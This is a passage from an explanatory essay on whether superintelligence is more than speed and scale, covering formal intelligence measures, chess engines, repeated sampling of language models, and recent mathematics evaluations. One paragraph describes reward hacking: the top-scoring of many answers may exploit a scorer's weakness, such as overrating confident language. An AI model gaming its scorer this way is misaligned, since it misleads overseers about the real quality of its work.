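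The two arguments are compatible, because Erdil describes chips that exist and Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics allows. *llms can be faster*, a note on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, also argues that no law of nature limits AI to the speed of human thought, even if AI never becomes much more intelligent than people. But such speed would be expensive. An engineer who works on AI chips estimated, in reply to Erdil, that a model the size of GPT-3.5 could run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection had its own multiplying circuit, which would take around 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Another commenter objected that signals would need time to cross so much silicon, and the engineer proposed dividing it among 10,000 chips. The engineer still didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because slower systems that share hardware get more economic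 value from the same silicon. Companies may therefore choose to run many slower minds instead of one very fast one.

### Three forms and what they could build

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "vastly qualitatively smarter" than a human mind. The paper proposes making AI safer by restricting its memory, clock speed and electricity, but warns that a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

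The forms are good at different things. According to Grace's summary, a collective does best on tasks that people can split up and work on simultaneously, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence could do tasks that humans can't do in practice at all. To explain this, Bostrom compares people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. He calls the tasks that each form can do by itself its *direct reach*. But he thinks each form could eventually build the others, so their *indirect reach*, the tasks they can eventually get done, is the same. A fast mind could spend subjective centuries designing a better one, a large organisation could do the research with many people, and a brilliant mind could design faster chips or copy itself.

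Vinge's fast dog has the same direct reach as an ordinary dog but finishes tasks sooner. To do anything more, it would have to build a cleverer mind, which is at least as far beyond it as geometry is. Speed alone therefore gives it no extra indirect reach, and neither would having ten million dogs, whether they took turns or worked together.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do everything a human intellect can, but faster, so the sped-up dog doesn't qualify and doesn't refute him. The pack of dogs doesn't qualify as a collective superintelligence because a collective has to outperform every existing cognitive system, whatever its members are like. The test does show that a fast human mind can build the other forms of superintelligence because it has human abilities, and that its speed only determines how soon. If ordinary people ever build a superintelligence,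 they will have had the same indirect reach all along.

It is also unclear how capable the human has to be. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the form by what a "typical human mind" can do. Most people can't design a microchip, let alone a better mind, and it isn't obvious that more time would be enough. A first-rate engineer with a thousand years seems more likely to succeed. But even the engineer would need a factory, and if it took three years to build, a mind running at a million times human speed would wait three million subjective years for the first chip. The idea of equal indirect reach doesn't account for these waits, which matter a good deal to anybody asking what a system could do this year.

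Some readers of Bostrom argue that the quality of an intelligence reduces to its speed, since a person with enough time could carry out any computation by hand.

### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

Grace argues that a fast mind can do most of what a comparable group can. Suppose a thousand people finish a job in a day. One person thinking a thousand times faster could do each of their shares in turn and also finish in a day, without having to coordinate with anyone. The reverse doesn't hold, because a thousand people can't get through a long chain of reasoning a thousand times faster if each step depends on the one before. Grace's own example is finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one.

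Organisations can also be slower than the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can intervene as quickly as anyone would if their own gum were being stolen. Target itself does no thinking at that moment. It may have been much smarter than any individual when it set up the procedures that put the employee there, but Grace notes that doing so could have taken months or years.

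Each added member may also contribute less than the last. Phil Goetz, commenting on Grace's notes, says that he counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames poor organisation, above all science's limited capacity to notice good work. Others reply that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries, and one describes graphene experiments that went from fairly simple to "insanely hard" within a few years. Goetz hadn't published his counts, and both explanations could be true. If Goetz is right, better organisation would help a group, whereas harder problems would slow down a fast mind too.

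Grace raises one exception to her own argument, which is that the members of a group often know different things and approach problems differently. The benefit is easiest to see when people estimate a number. If *n* people make errors of typical size *s*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, then the typical error of their average is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Averaging the estimates of a thousand people whose errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) shrinks the error to about 3% of one person's. If *r* is 0.5, the error stays at about 71%, and adding another million people makes almost no difference. A single fast mind that makes a thousand estimates is likely to repeat its mistakes, so it may be much closer to the case where *r* is 0.5.

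Grace answers that one fast system could take different approaches at different times. At a million times human speed, it could spend ten years on each of a thousand specialities in under four days. It would need enough memory to hold them all, and it would have to avoid becoming Vinge's tape loop on the second day. It is harder to say whether it would also come to doubt what it had always taken for granted, since people often need somebody else to prompt that doubt.

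A group of perfect copies has the same weakness. Each copy starts with the same knowledge and blind spots, so a million of them may agree only because they are the same mind. The exception Grace allows therefore applies better to groups of different people than to groups of copies. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which developers train one instance on many simulated or replayed lifetimes of experience to make it a specialist, then copy the specialist. They imagine both vast collectives of nearly identical agents and markets of very diverse ones.

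### Speed and scale in the digital advantages

The six advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues list can be sorted by whether they increase serial speed, scale or neither.

| Advantage | Speed or scale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Mostly scale | The system takes in more material at once, although writing an answer step by step also needs speed |
| Faster internal processing | Both | Quicker steps in sequence are speed, and more steps side by side are scale |
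| Larger memory | Scale | The system holds more at a time |
| Moving between computers | Neither | The move itself changes nothing, though the new computer may be faster or larger |
| Perfect copying | Scale | More copies work at the same time |
| Sharing experience | Scale | Each copy can draw on what all the others have met |

Four of the six are mainly about scale, and none is about serial speed alone. The thought experiments are mostly about fast minds, but most items on this list would help a machine that thought no faster than a person.

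Bostrom expects machines to improve easily on human working memory, which holds four or five items. A sheet of paper can store far more, but a commenter on Grace's notes suggests that human working memory may be limited by the work of comparing the items. If a mind had to try them in every possible order, nine items would take about 3,000 times as much work as five.

Sharing experience is the clearest way for copies to improve one another. Identical AI systems can pool the adjustments that training makes to each of them, so ten thousand copies that each practise for a day could all benefit from ten thousand days of practice. Human surgeons can't pool their learning this way. Genewein and colleagues caution that a copy that learns only from recordings of another's decisions may lack the information to tell which results those decisions caused, and may have to make some of the mistakes itself.

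## What formal theory says about speed and intelligence

Thought experiments about fast minds depend heavily on what we imagine staying the same. A mathematical definition of intelligence is less flexible, because anything that affects the score has to enter through the formula. The best-known definition is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and both men co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and its formula for this has no term for the agent's speed.

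### A score without a clock

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the player wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a player who notices can do better.

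An agent's score adds up its results in every environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
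- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 30-bit environment counts about a millionth as much as a 10-bit one.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

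The weights favour agents that expect simple patterns. Most people, for example, continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weights also penalise narrow specialists. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excelled at one fairly complex game but could do nothing else, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

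The formula counts turns but doesn't measure how long each one takes. A player who needs a microsecond for each guess and one who needs a century have the same Υ if they make the same guesses. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, consider this a major limitation, because an agent could score well while needing so much computation that it never acted. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, has this problem. No computer could run it, because it weighs every environment that could have produced what it has seen and every possible future.

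Legg and Hutter deliberately left speed out of their definition of intelligence. They consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limited resources. It is superfluous if the limits are a fact of nature, because they already hold back every real agent. It is wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They would also accept an agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table, as long as the answers were good. Their argument that including limits is superfluous seems weaker than their argument that it is wrong. Slowness only holds back an agent if the world changes while it computes, and in their framework the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes.

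The score does depend on how many turns an agent needs to learn. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the reward halves every turn. If the agent takes twenty turns to notice this pattern, only about a millionth of the total reward is left to earn. An agent that notices after two turns would do far better, however long it thinks between turns.

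Υ is less useful for measuring how far a superintelligence would exceed people. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on performance in the simpler ones. A machine whose main advantage over people was in very complicated tasks might therefore have a Υ only slightly higher than theirs. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity.

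### Worlds that don't wait

Schaul and colleagues prefer environments that keep running while the agent thinks, with "pass" as its action until it decides. Suppose two people play a game with falling blocks and would put every block in the same place, but one takes two seconds to decide and the other takes eight. If the game pauses for each decision, they tie. If each block lands after five seconds, the slower player mostly passes, so she behaves differently and scores lower. Speed now affects what the agent does, though the formula for Υ hasn't changed. However, a player who decides in a millisecond does no better than one who takes two seconds unless she uses the spare time to find better moves.

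Including speed in the score directly is harder. Schaul and colleagues warn that if agents earn points per second, "hyperactive" ones can do well by acting randomly at enormous speed, since many small rewards add up. Averaging the reward over the number of moves prevents this, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that an agent can then move at random until its average happens to be good and stop. They counter this by ignoring more of the agent's latest moves the longer it rests. If it makes ten moves in the first minute of a ten-minute session and then does nothing, only its first move counts.

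Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an "anytime intelligence test" for subjects of any speed, from microchips to apes. An examiner can stop it at any moment, and the estimate should improve the longer it runs. It works as follows:

1. The test starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent one microsecond to play.
2. The agent plays in an environment it hasn't met before. Its average reward can be anything from −1 to 1, and random play earns 0 on average.
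3. The difficulty rises after a positive reward and falls after a negative one. A reward of 0.4, for example, raises it by 20%.
4. The playing time grows by half, and the agent moves to another environment.
5. When the examiner stops the test, the score is the average reward over all the rounds.

A person who needs one second to act earns nothing in the first 35 rounds, which together last about three seconds. A ten-minute test has time for 48 rounds, so she can earn rewards in only 13 of them. A machine that acts within a microsecond, but otherwise does as well as she does, would earn rewards in all 48 and finish with almost four times her score. In a year-long test, its score would still be almost twice hers. Speed matters less as the test gets longer, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, but the test must be very long to reduce the effect much. They also offer a version that counts moves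 instead of seconds, in which speed has no effect.

They argue for including time because a system with a decent answer now and a better one later seems more adaptable than a system with no good answer for a long while. They also argue that ignoring computation would make intelligence seem too easy to build, because a program could try every possibility. But they accept that "dull agents" seem unable to solve many hard problems even with infinite time. In a later paper, *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow communication would have severely hindered him on ordinary intelligence tests without making him any less intelligent. They also report that a prototype of their own test did not measure intelligence properly.

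### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks what would happen if computing power grew without limit. He quotes an argument that begins with computers doubling in speed every two years. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling takes two years of *their* time. The first takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on:

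2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, the machines become infinitely fast within four years, though Hutter expects physics to prevent this. He also argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, because the effect depends on what speeds up.

If a simulated world and everyone in it run a thousand times faster, the inhabitants won't notice unless they can see an outside clock. They will have the same ideas in the same order. To outsiders, they will seem to speed up until nobody can follow what they are doing.

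If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, but the agent also receives less information per subjective hour. He suspects there is a limit to what even a very fast thinker can do with limited information. Vinge's prisoner would reach that limit if his escape depended on something he could learn only from the jailers.

If only the world speeds up, the agent learns more before each decision but has less time to think. Hutter compares this to very slow colleagues starting to work faster. You would get more done, even though you would seem slower beside them. The benefit is again limited, because an agent with fixed computing power can search through only so much information.

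Hutter also considers using the extra computing power to add more people to the simulated world. Each person would be no more intelligent than before, although a larger society could invent things faster. He doubts that adding people would reliably make the society as a whole more intelligent, because he sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

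There may also be a limit to how intelligent anything can be. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player who never made a mistake would be as intelligent as possible, and running her a million times faster would only make her move sooner. Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to work through every continuation to the end of the game, but no practical computer could do this. Chess players can therefore keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

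Hutter shows that whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose perfect chess play has an intelligence *I* of 1, and successive programs reach 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. If we measure intelligence by 1 ÷ (1 − *I*) instead, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the scores grow without limit. He finds the original scale more plausible, because the last tiny improvement probably isn't an enormous gain in intelligence. In a competition, though, a tiny advantage might decide who wins.

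The real world is much richer than chess, but AIXI's score is an upper bound on Υ there too. Hutter doubts that people are close to the bound, though he can't rule it out. If they were, advanced machines would differ from people mainly in speed and available information, and people could understand the machines by recording them and playing the recording in slow motion.

Hutter concludes that "it is non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". He questions whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if they always give the same answers, and the two score the same on Υ. But many programs give better answers when they have more time, so running them faster gives better answers by a deadline. Some eventually find the best answer, while others stop improving before they reach it, especially on complicated learning problems. Hutter is still confident that people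 are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if he can't say exactly what makes the difference.

### Pencil, paper and enough time

Some people think a superintelligence would differ from a human only in being faster and having more memory. Their argument starts from a result in the theory of computation. A *universal* computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil, enough paper and the right instructions can do the same. They conclude that a person could work out anything a superintelligence could.

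The physicist David Deutsch uses this argument against the idea that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he says that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can provide them, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critical blog post, Deutsch thinks all people are "universal explainers" who can in principle grasp any computable idea, so they differ in what they know rather than in how intelligent they are.

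A 2026 version of the argument holds that an AI with more memory, faster processing and the ability to share knowledge between copies would be "super-equipped" but would not think in a basically new way. It claims that there are exactly eight basic ways for a mind to deal with conflicting demands and limited resources, and that no machine will find a ninth. The main support for this claim is that a ninth is hard to imagine. Even if the list is complete, it doesn't limit how well a mind can use the eight. For example, a beginner and a grandmaster may do the same kinds of thinking about a chess position, but the grandmaster does it much better.

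"Enough time" can also be very long. The lowest estimate Hutter cites for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as Erdil's figure. A person doing one operation a second on paper, without sleep, would need more than 30 million years to reproduce one second of another person's thinking.

She would also make mistakes. If she got 5% of the steps wrong, her chance of completing a thousand steps correctly would be less than one in 10²². Doing each step eleven times and accepting the most common answer would raise that chance to over 99%, if her mistakes were independent. So a slow and careless person can get accurate results by spending more time, as the universality argument requires.

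*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that the argument confuses what a mind could do in principle with how well it performs. Two universal computers with very different speeds and amounts of memory are not equally capable. This objection works against Deutsch's claim that people are equally intelligent, and it defends definitions of superintelligence based on performance. But it doesn't refute the claim that a superintelligence would only be faster and have more memory, because it is based on differences in speed and memory.

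A better objection is that carrying out a procedure is different from understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* writes that someone could build a gigantic computer that simulated a human being in the finest physical detail and still not understand it in the usual sense. Someone who spent 30 million years doing the simulation's arithmetic might have no idea what the simulated person was thinking.

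The person also needs to know which procedure to carry out. A monkey with the fastest computer in the world might know that it wanted bananas, but it wouldn't know what program to write to get them. Universality guarantees that a person can follow the right instructions once she has them. She could try to find them by testing every possible program, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, and at 100 bits there are more than 10³⁰.

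### What a million-fold speed-up buys

Many problems grow this quickly. If each step offers *b* choices, there are *b*ᵈ ways to make *d* decisions in a row. A mind that checks them all and becomes *k* times faster can look further ahead in the same time, but only by:

extra steps = log *k* ÷ log *b*

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. In the table, each player's turn counts as one move.

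| Speed-up | Extra yes-or-no decisions | Extra chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 10 | 1.9 |
| A million times | 20 | 3.9 |
| A billion times | 30 | 5.8 |

A chess player who checks every possibility therefore sees just under four moves further if she becomes a million times faster. To see ten moves further, she would have to become almost three quadrillion times faster.

Other work benefits much more from speed. A clerk who becomes a million times faster can read a million times as many documents in the same time. If he has to compare every document with every other, he can handle only about a thousand times as many, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents.

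A better method can make the search unnecessary. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 1,001, and whoever takes the last match wins. The number of possible games has 265 digits. That is far too many games to check, and a player who became a million times faster could handle only about 23 more matches. But the first player can win with a simple method, always leaving a multiple of four. She takes one match to leave 1,000, and after each of her opponent's moves she takes enough matches to bring the two moves to a total of four. She can do this at an ordinary human pace and will win however fast her opponent is.

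The trick doesn't make her any faster at chess, though anyone who insists that intelligence is only speed can say that, in a sense, it makes her vastly faster at this game. Faster hardware speeds up every calculation by the same factor, whereas a new method can make one impossible problem easy and leave the others unchanged.

Speed can still help a mind find new methods. A fast player could work through every pile of up to twenty matches, notice that the player to move loses at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and guess the rule. This is the strongest point in favour of the universality argument, and the calculations above don't refute it, because they apply to a mind that keeps using the same method. How much speed helps in finding a better method depends on whether the mind can recognise a pattern and how many other ideas it has to try first.

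Nobody has proved that the hardest searches are unavoidable. Many computer scientists rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles where you must label many statements "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of conditions. Under this hypothesis, the time to solve them must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of statements. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations. If one were correct, better methods would exist for some problems that now seem to need enormous searches. Legg and Hutter make a similar point when they object to a rival definition of intelligence that includes only problems with known kinds of efficient solution. They say an agent able to solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent.

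### Fifty bits a second

In all these examples, extra speed and memory are at worst useless. But Neil Lawrence argues that people form compact models of the world because they can take in and express so little information. If he is right, extra capacity could sometimes be a disadvantage.

In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interviewer cites a study that puts conscious human thought at about 50 bits a second. At that rate, a person awake sixteen hours a day would take in about ten gigabytes over eighty years, less than many phones can store. Deutsch thinks the figure is too low, because the brain does some work in parallel. But even if it were a hundred times higher, people couldn't keep a full record of what happens around them. They have to remember something shorter, such as the rule "the numbers go up by two" instead of the numbers themselves.

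A machine that can store everything has less need for rules like this. Legg and Hutter's simple agents can illustrate the problem. The basic one remembers which action was rewarded after each observation. It can't learn the game that rewards doing the opposite of last time, because it doesn't remember its last move. A longer memory solves this, but suppose another agent remembers its last twenty moves and treats every sequence as a new situation. With two possible actions, it has to learn what to do in more than a million situations separately, and nearly all the reward will be gone long before it finishes. An agent that remembers only one move can learn the game almost immediately.

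The agent with the longer memory does badly because it can't generalise. If it could, it would learn that only the last move matters and ignore the other nineteen. More information can't reduce the best result available to an agent that can ignore it. Lawrence's argument must therefore be about whether a system ever learns to simplify.

Developers can set a machine a task that requires it to simplify, however much data it can take in. In the Hutter Prize, a competition that Legg and Hutter described in 2007, programs originally had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as far as possible. To compress the text well, a program has to find regularities in the language and in the facts that the articles describe.

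## Experiments on whether more processing gives better results

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimating how good each resulting position is. It can improve by examining more positions or by making better estimates, so chess is convenient for comparing speed with judgement. IBM's Deep Blue relied mainly on speed when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It could examine around 200 million positions a second, and estimated their value with rules that its designers had written and tuned with help from grandmasters.

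### The program that searched less

Twenty years later, the strongest programs still worked in much the same way, but DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network. It began by playing at random and learned from the results of games against itself (Google DeepMind, 2018). Running a large network takes much longer than applying simple rules, so AlphaZero examined far fewer positions. An early version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), lists 80,000 positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), gives about 60,000 and 60 million.

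AlphaZero still beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest, Scientific American reported. It had already won a shorter match by 28 wins to none, but critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute for every move. In the longer match, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish used its settings from a computer chess championship, according to chess24. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

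The researchers also played games in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had about thirty times as long as AlphaZero. Speed still mattered, but AlphaZero's better judgement made up for searching far fewer positions.

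Positions per second is a poor measure of total processing, however. AlphaZero ran on chips designed for neural networks and did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish. It had also practised on around 60 million games, which would take a person almost 7,000 years at one game an hour, day and night. AlphaZero's judgement came from this huge amount of processing before the match. Speed and scale did produce mastery here, but this required a program that could learn. Deep Blue's rules were fixed, so playing 60 million games would not have improved it.

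Later programs combined the two approaches. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to its fast search to get better estimates, but running the network cut its speed by more than a third. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that, on the same computer, Stockfish 8 and 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second and Stockfish 12 examined 4.6 million. In an endgame from one of the AlphaZero games, the two faster versions rated Black slightly better, while Stockfish 12 rated the position even.

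### Asking the same question 250 times

With language models, there is a much simpler way to use more processing, which is to ask the same question again. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 250 attempts have about a 92% chance of including a right answer. If each has a 0.01% chance, 250 attempts have a 2.5% chance of including one, and 10,000 attempts have only a 63% chance. If each has no chance, making more attempts doesn't help.

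In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated attempts give better results, using models that are now old. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt, so a weaker model could overtake a stronger one through repetition alone. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the price.

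The model's chance of fixing a fault must have varied greatly from one fault to another, and been close to zero for many. If it had been 15.9% for every fault, five attempts would have been enough to fix more than half of them, and 250 would have fixed practically all, but the model still failed on 44%. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition will help.

The Pythia models, a family of small language models, did even worse on competitive programming problems. Eight of them made 10,000 attempts at each problem and never solved one. Even so, *p* may have been above zero, since a model with a 0.01% chance of success would fail 10,000 times in a row more than a third of the time. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any program. Similarly, the translator who never finds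 the pun might find it in her trillionth draft, but nobody could read that many drafts. This is why the definition of quality refers to *practicable* time.

The limits of one model may not apply to the next. Brown and colleagues raised the share of math word problems that another small Pythia model solved from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. A year later, the research organisation Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) rules out a "gold mine" of further problems that GPT-5 could solve with another hundred tries. This finding applies to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and a better model can have a good chance at problems where an older one had almost none. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes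 the error that comes from having too few samples, which more attempts reduce, from the error that comes from the model itself, which they can't remove.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

A right answer among 250 is useful only if someone can identify it. This is easy with a combination lock, because the right combination opens it. Tests can also identify correct computer programs, though less reliably. For many other questions, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it.

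Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 250 attempts, the checker will accept two or three right answers and about five wrong ones. If we pick one of these at random, it will probably be wrong. Making 25,000 attempts doesn't help, because the checker will accept about 250 right answers and 495 wrong ones, which is the same proportion.

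Brown and colleagues found a large gap between producing right answers and selecting them on a set of mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. The researchers also tried to choose one answer per problem without looking at the solutions, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model to score the answers. Over the same range of attempts, the best improvement from either kind of method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer fails when the model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, even if it occasionally gets the right answer.

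More attempts can even make the chosen answer worse. If a scoring model has a weakness, such as overrating confident language, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers may be the one that benefits most from that weakness. The survey cites a mathematical analysis of this problem, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily solve it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cautions developers not to assume that a majority of judges converges on the truth, and advises them to remeasure a checker's error rate whenever they change the model that produces the answers.

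Even good tests can give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software faults had unreliable tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. They also ran the tests for 122 programming contest problems on solutions that the collection listed as correct, and for 35 of those problems at least one solution failed.

### Longer attempts

A model can also spend its extra processing on one long attempt, in which it tries something, sees what happens and revises its plan. This is closer to giving a person more time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two approaches. It tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and computer security. Each attempt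 had a limit of between 5 million and 100 million tokens. On the five sets outside computer security, this was 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. When its working record grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

Larger budgets helped a great deal in computer security, in mathematics and on difficult exam questions, but less on some other tasks. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets than older ones did. They solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. So the amount that a machine gains from extra processing seems to depend partly on how good it already is, much as a strong chess player gains more than a beginner from an extra hour. (The mathematics set had only 12 problems, so its results are less certain.)

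Separate attempts helped most on questions that a model could answer without tools or a lasting workspace, and least on tasks such as repairing software, where the model changes files and runs programs as it goes. This is probably because each new attempt at a repair starts from nothing, while a longer attempt can build on earlier work. McFadyen and colleagues also compared models that were told whether each submission was correct with models that received only an acknowledgement. This feedback mattered most on the exam questions and one set of software repairs, where the model could use it to decide whether to keep looking.

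### Sixty-eight open problems

The most informative recent test is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or promoted and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. An AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that makes checking nearly perfect by letting a computer verify every step of a proof. The AI had one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

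OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Every model had the same budget in dollars, but Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four, so Sol could read and write roughly twice as much text. The volume of text therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result. Astra may well do more computation for each token, though, so it didn't necessarily use less processing overall.

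A mistake in the test led to an unplanned experiment with larger budgets. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending at Sol's prices, and its failed attempts ran to about $550 before they stopped. With the extra money, Astra solved a third problem for $405, but the official score leaves out this solution. The problem, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two groups have the same total. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 1, 2 and 3 don't, because 1 + 2 = 3. Erdős conjectured that the largest number had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this in 27 hours.

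Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These are the results of all the attempts together:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets with different totals) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
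| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. The first run had already solved problem 1, so the later attempts added only problems 548 and 571. Spending more produced more solutions, but the cost per solution rose sharply.

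If Astra had a 5% chance of success on each of the 172 failed attempts, the odds against failing every time would be more than 6,000 to 1, so its chances were probably lower than that. If it had a 1% chance, it would fail every time about 18% of the time. In that case, 250 attempts at $300 each would probably solve any one of these problems for $75,000. But if its chances were practically zero, those 250 attempts would almost certainly fail too. Three attempts per problem are too few to distinguish between these two cases.

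Repeated attempts also gave some evidence that copies of one model can produce different ideas, though they often repeat one another. Adamczewski and Bloom made a first, superficial comparison of the solutions. The six solutions to problem 74 seemed to contain three different arguments, as did the four solutions to problem 126, while the two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same.

The scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it had to translate each proof into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone, on any budget, so we can't use it to separate the effect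 of better models from that of more attempts.

### What the machine remembers

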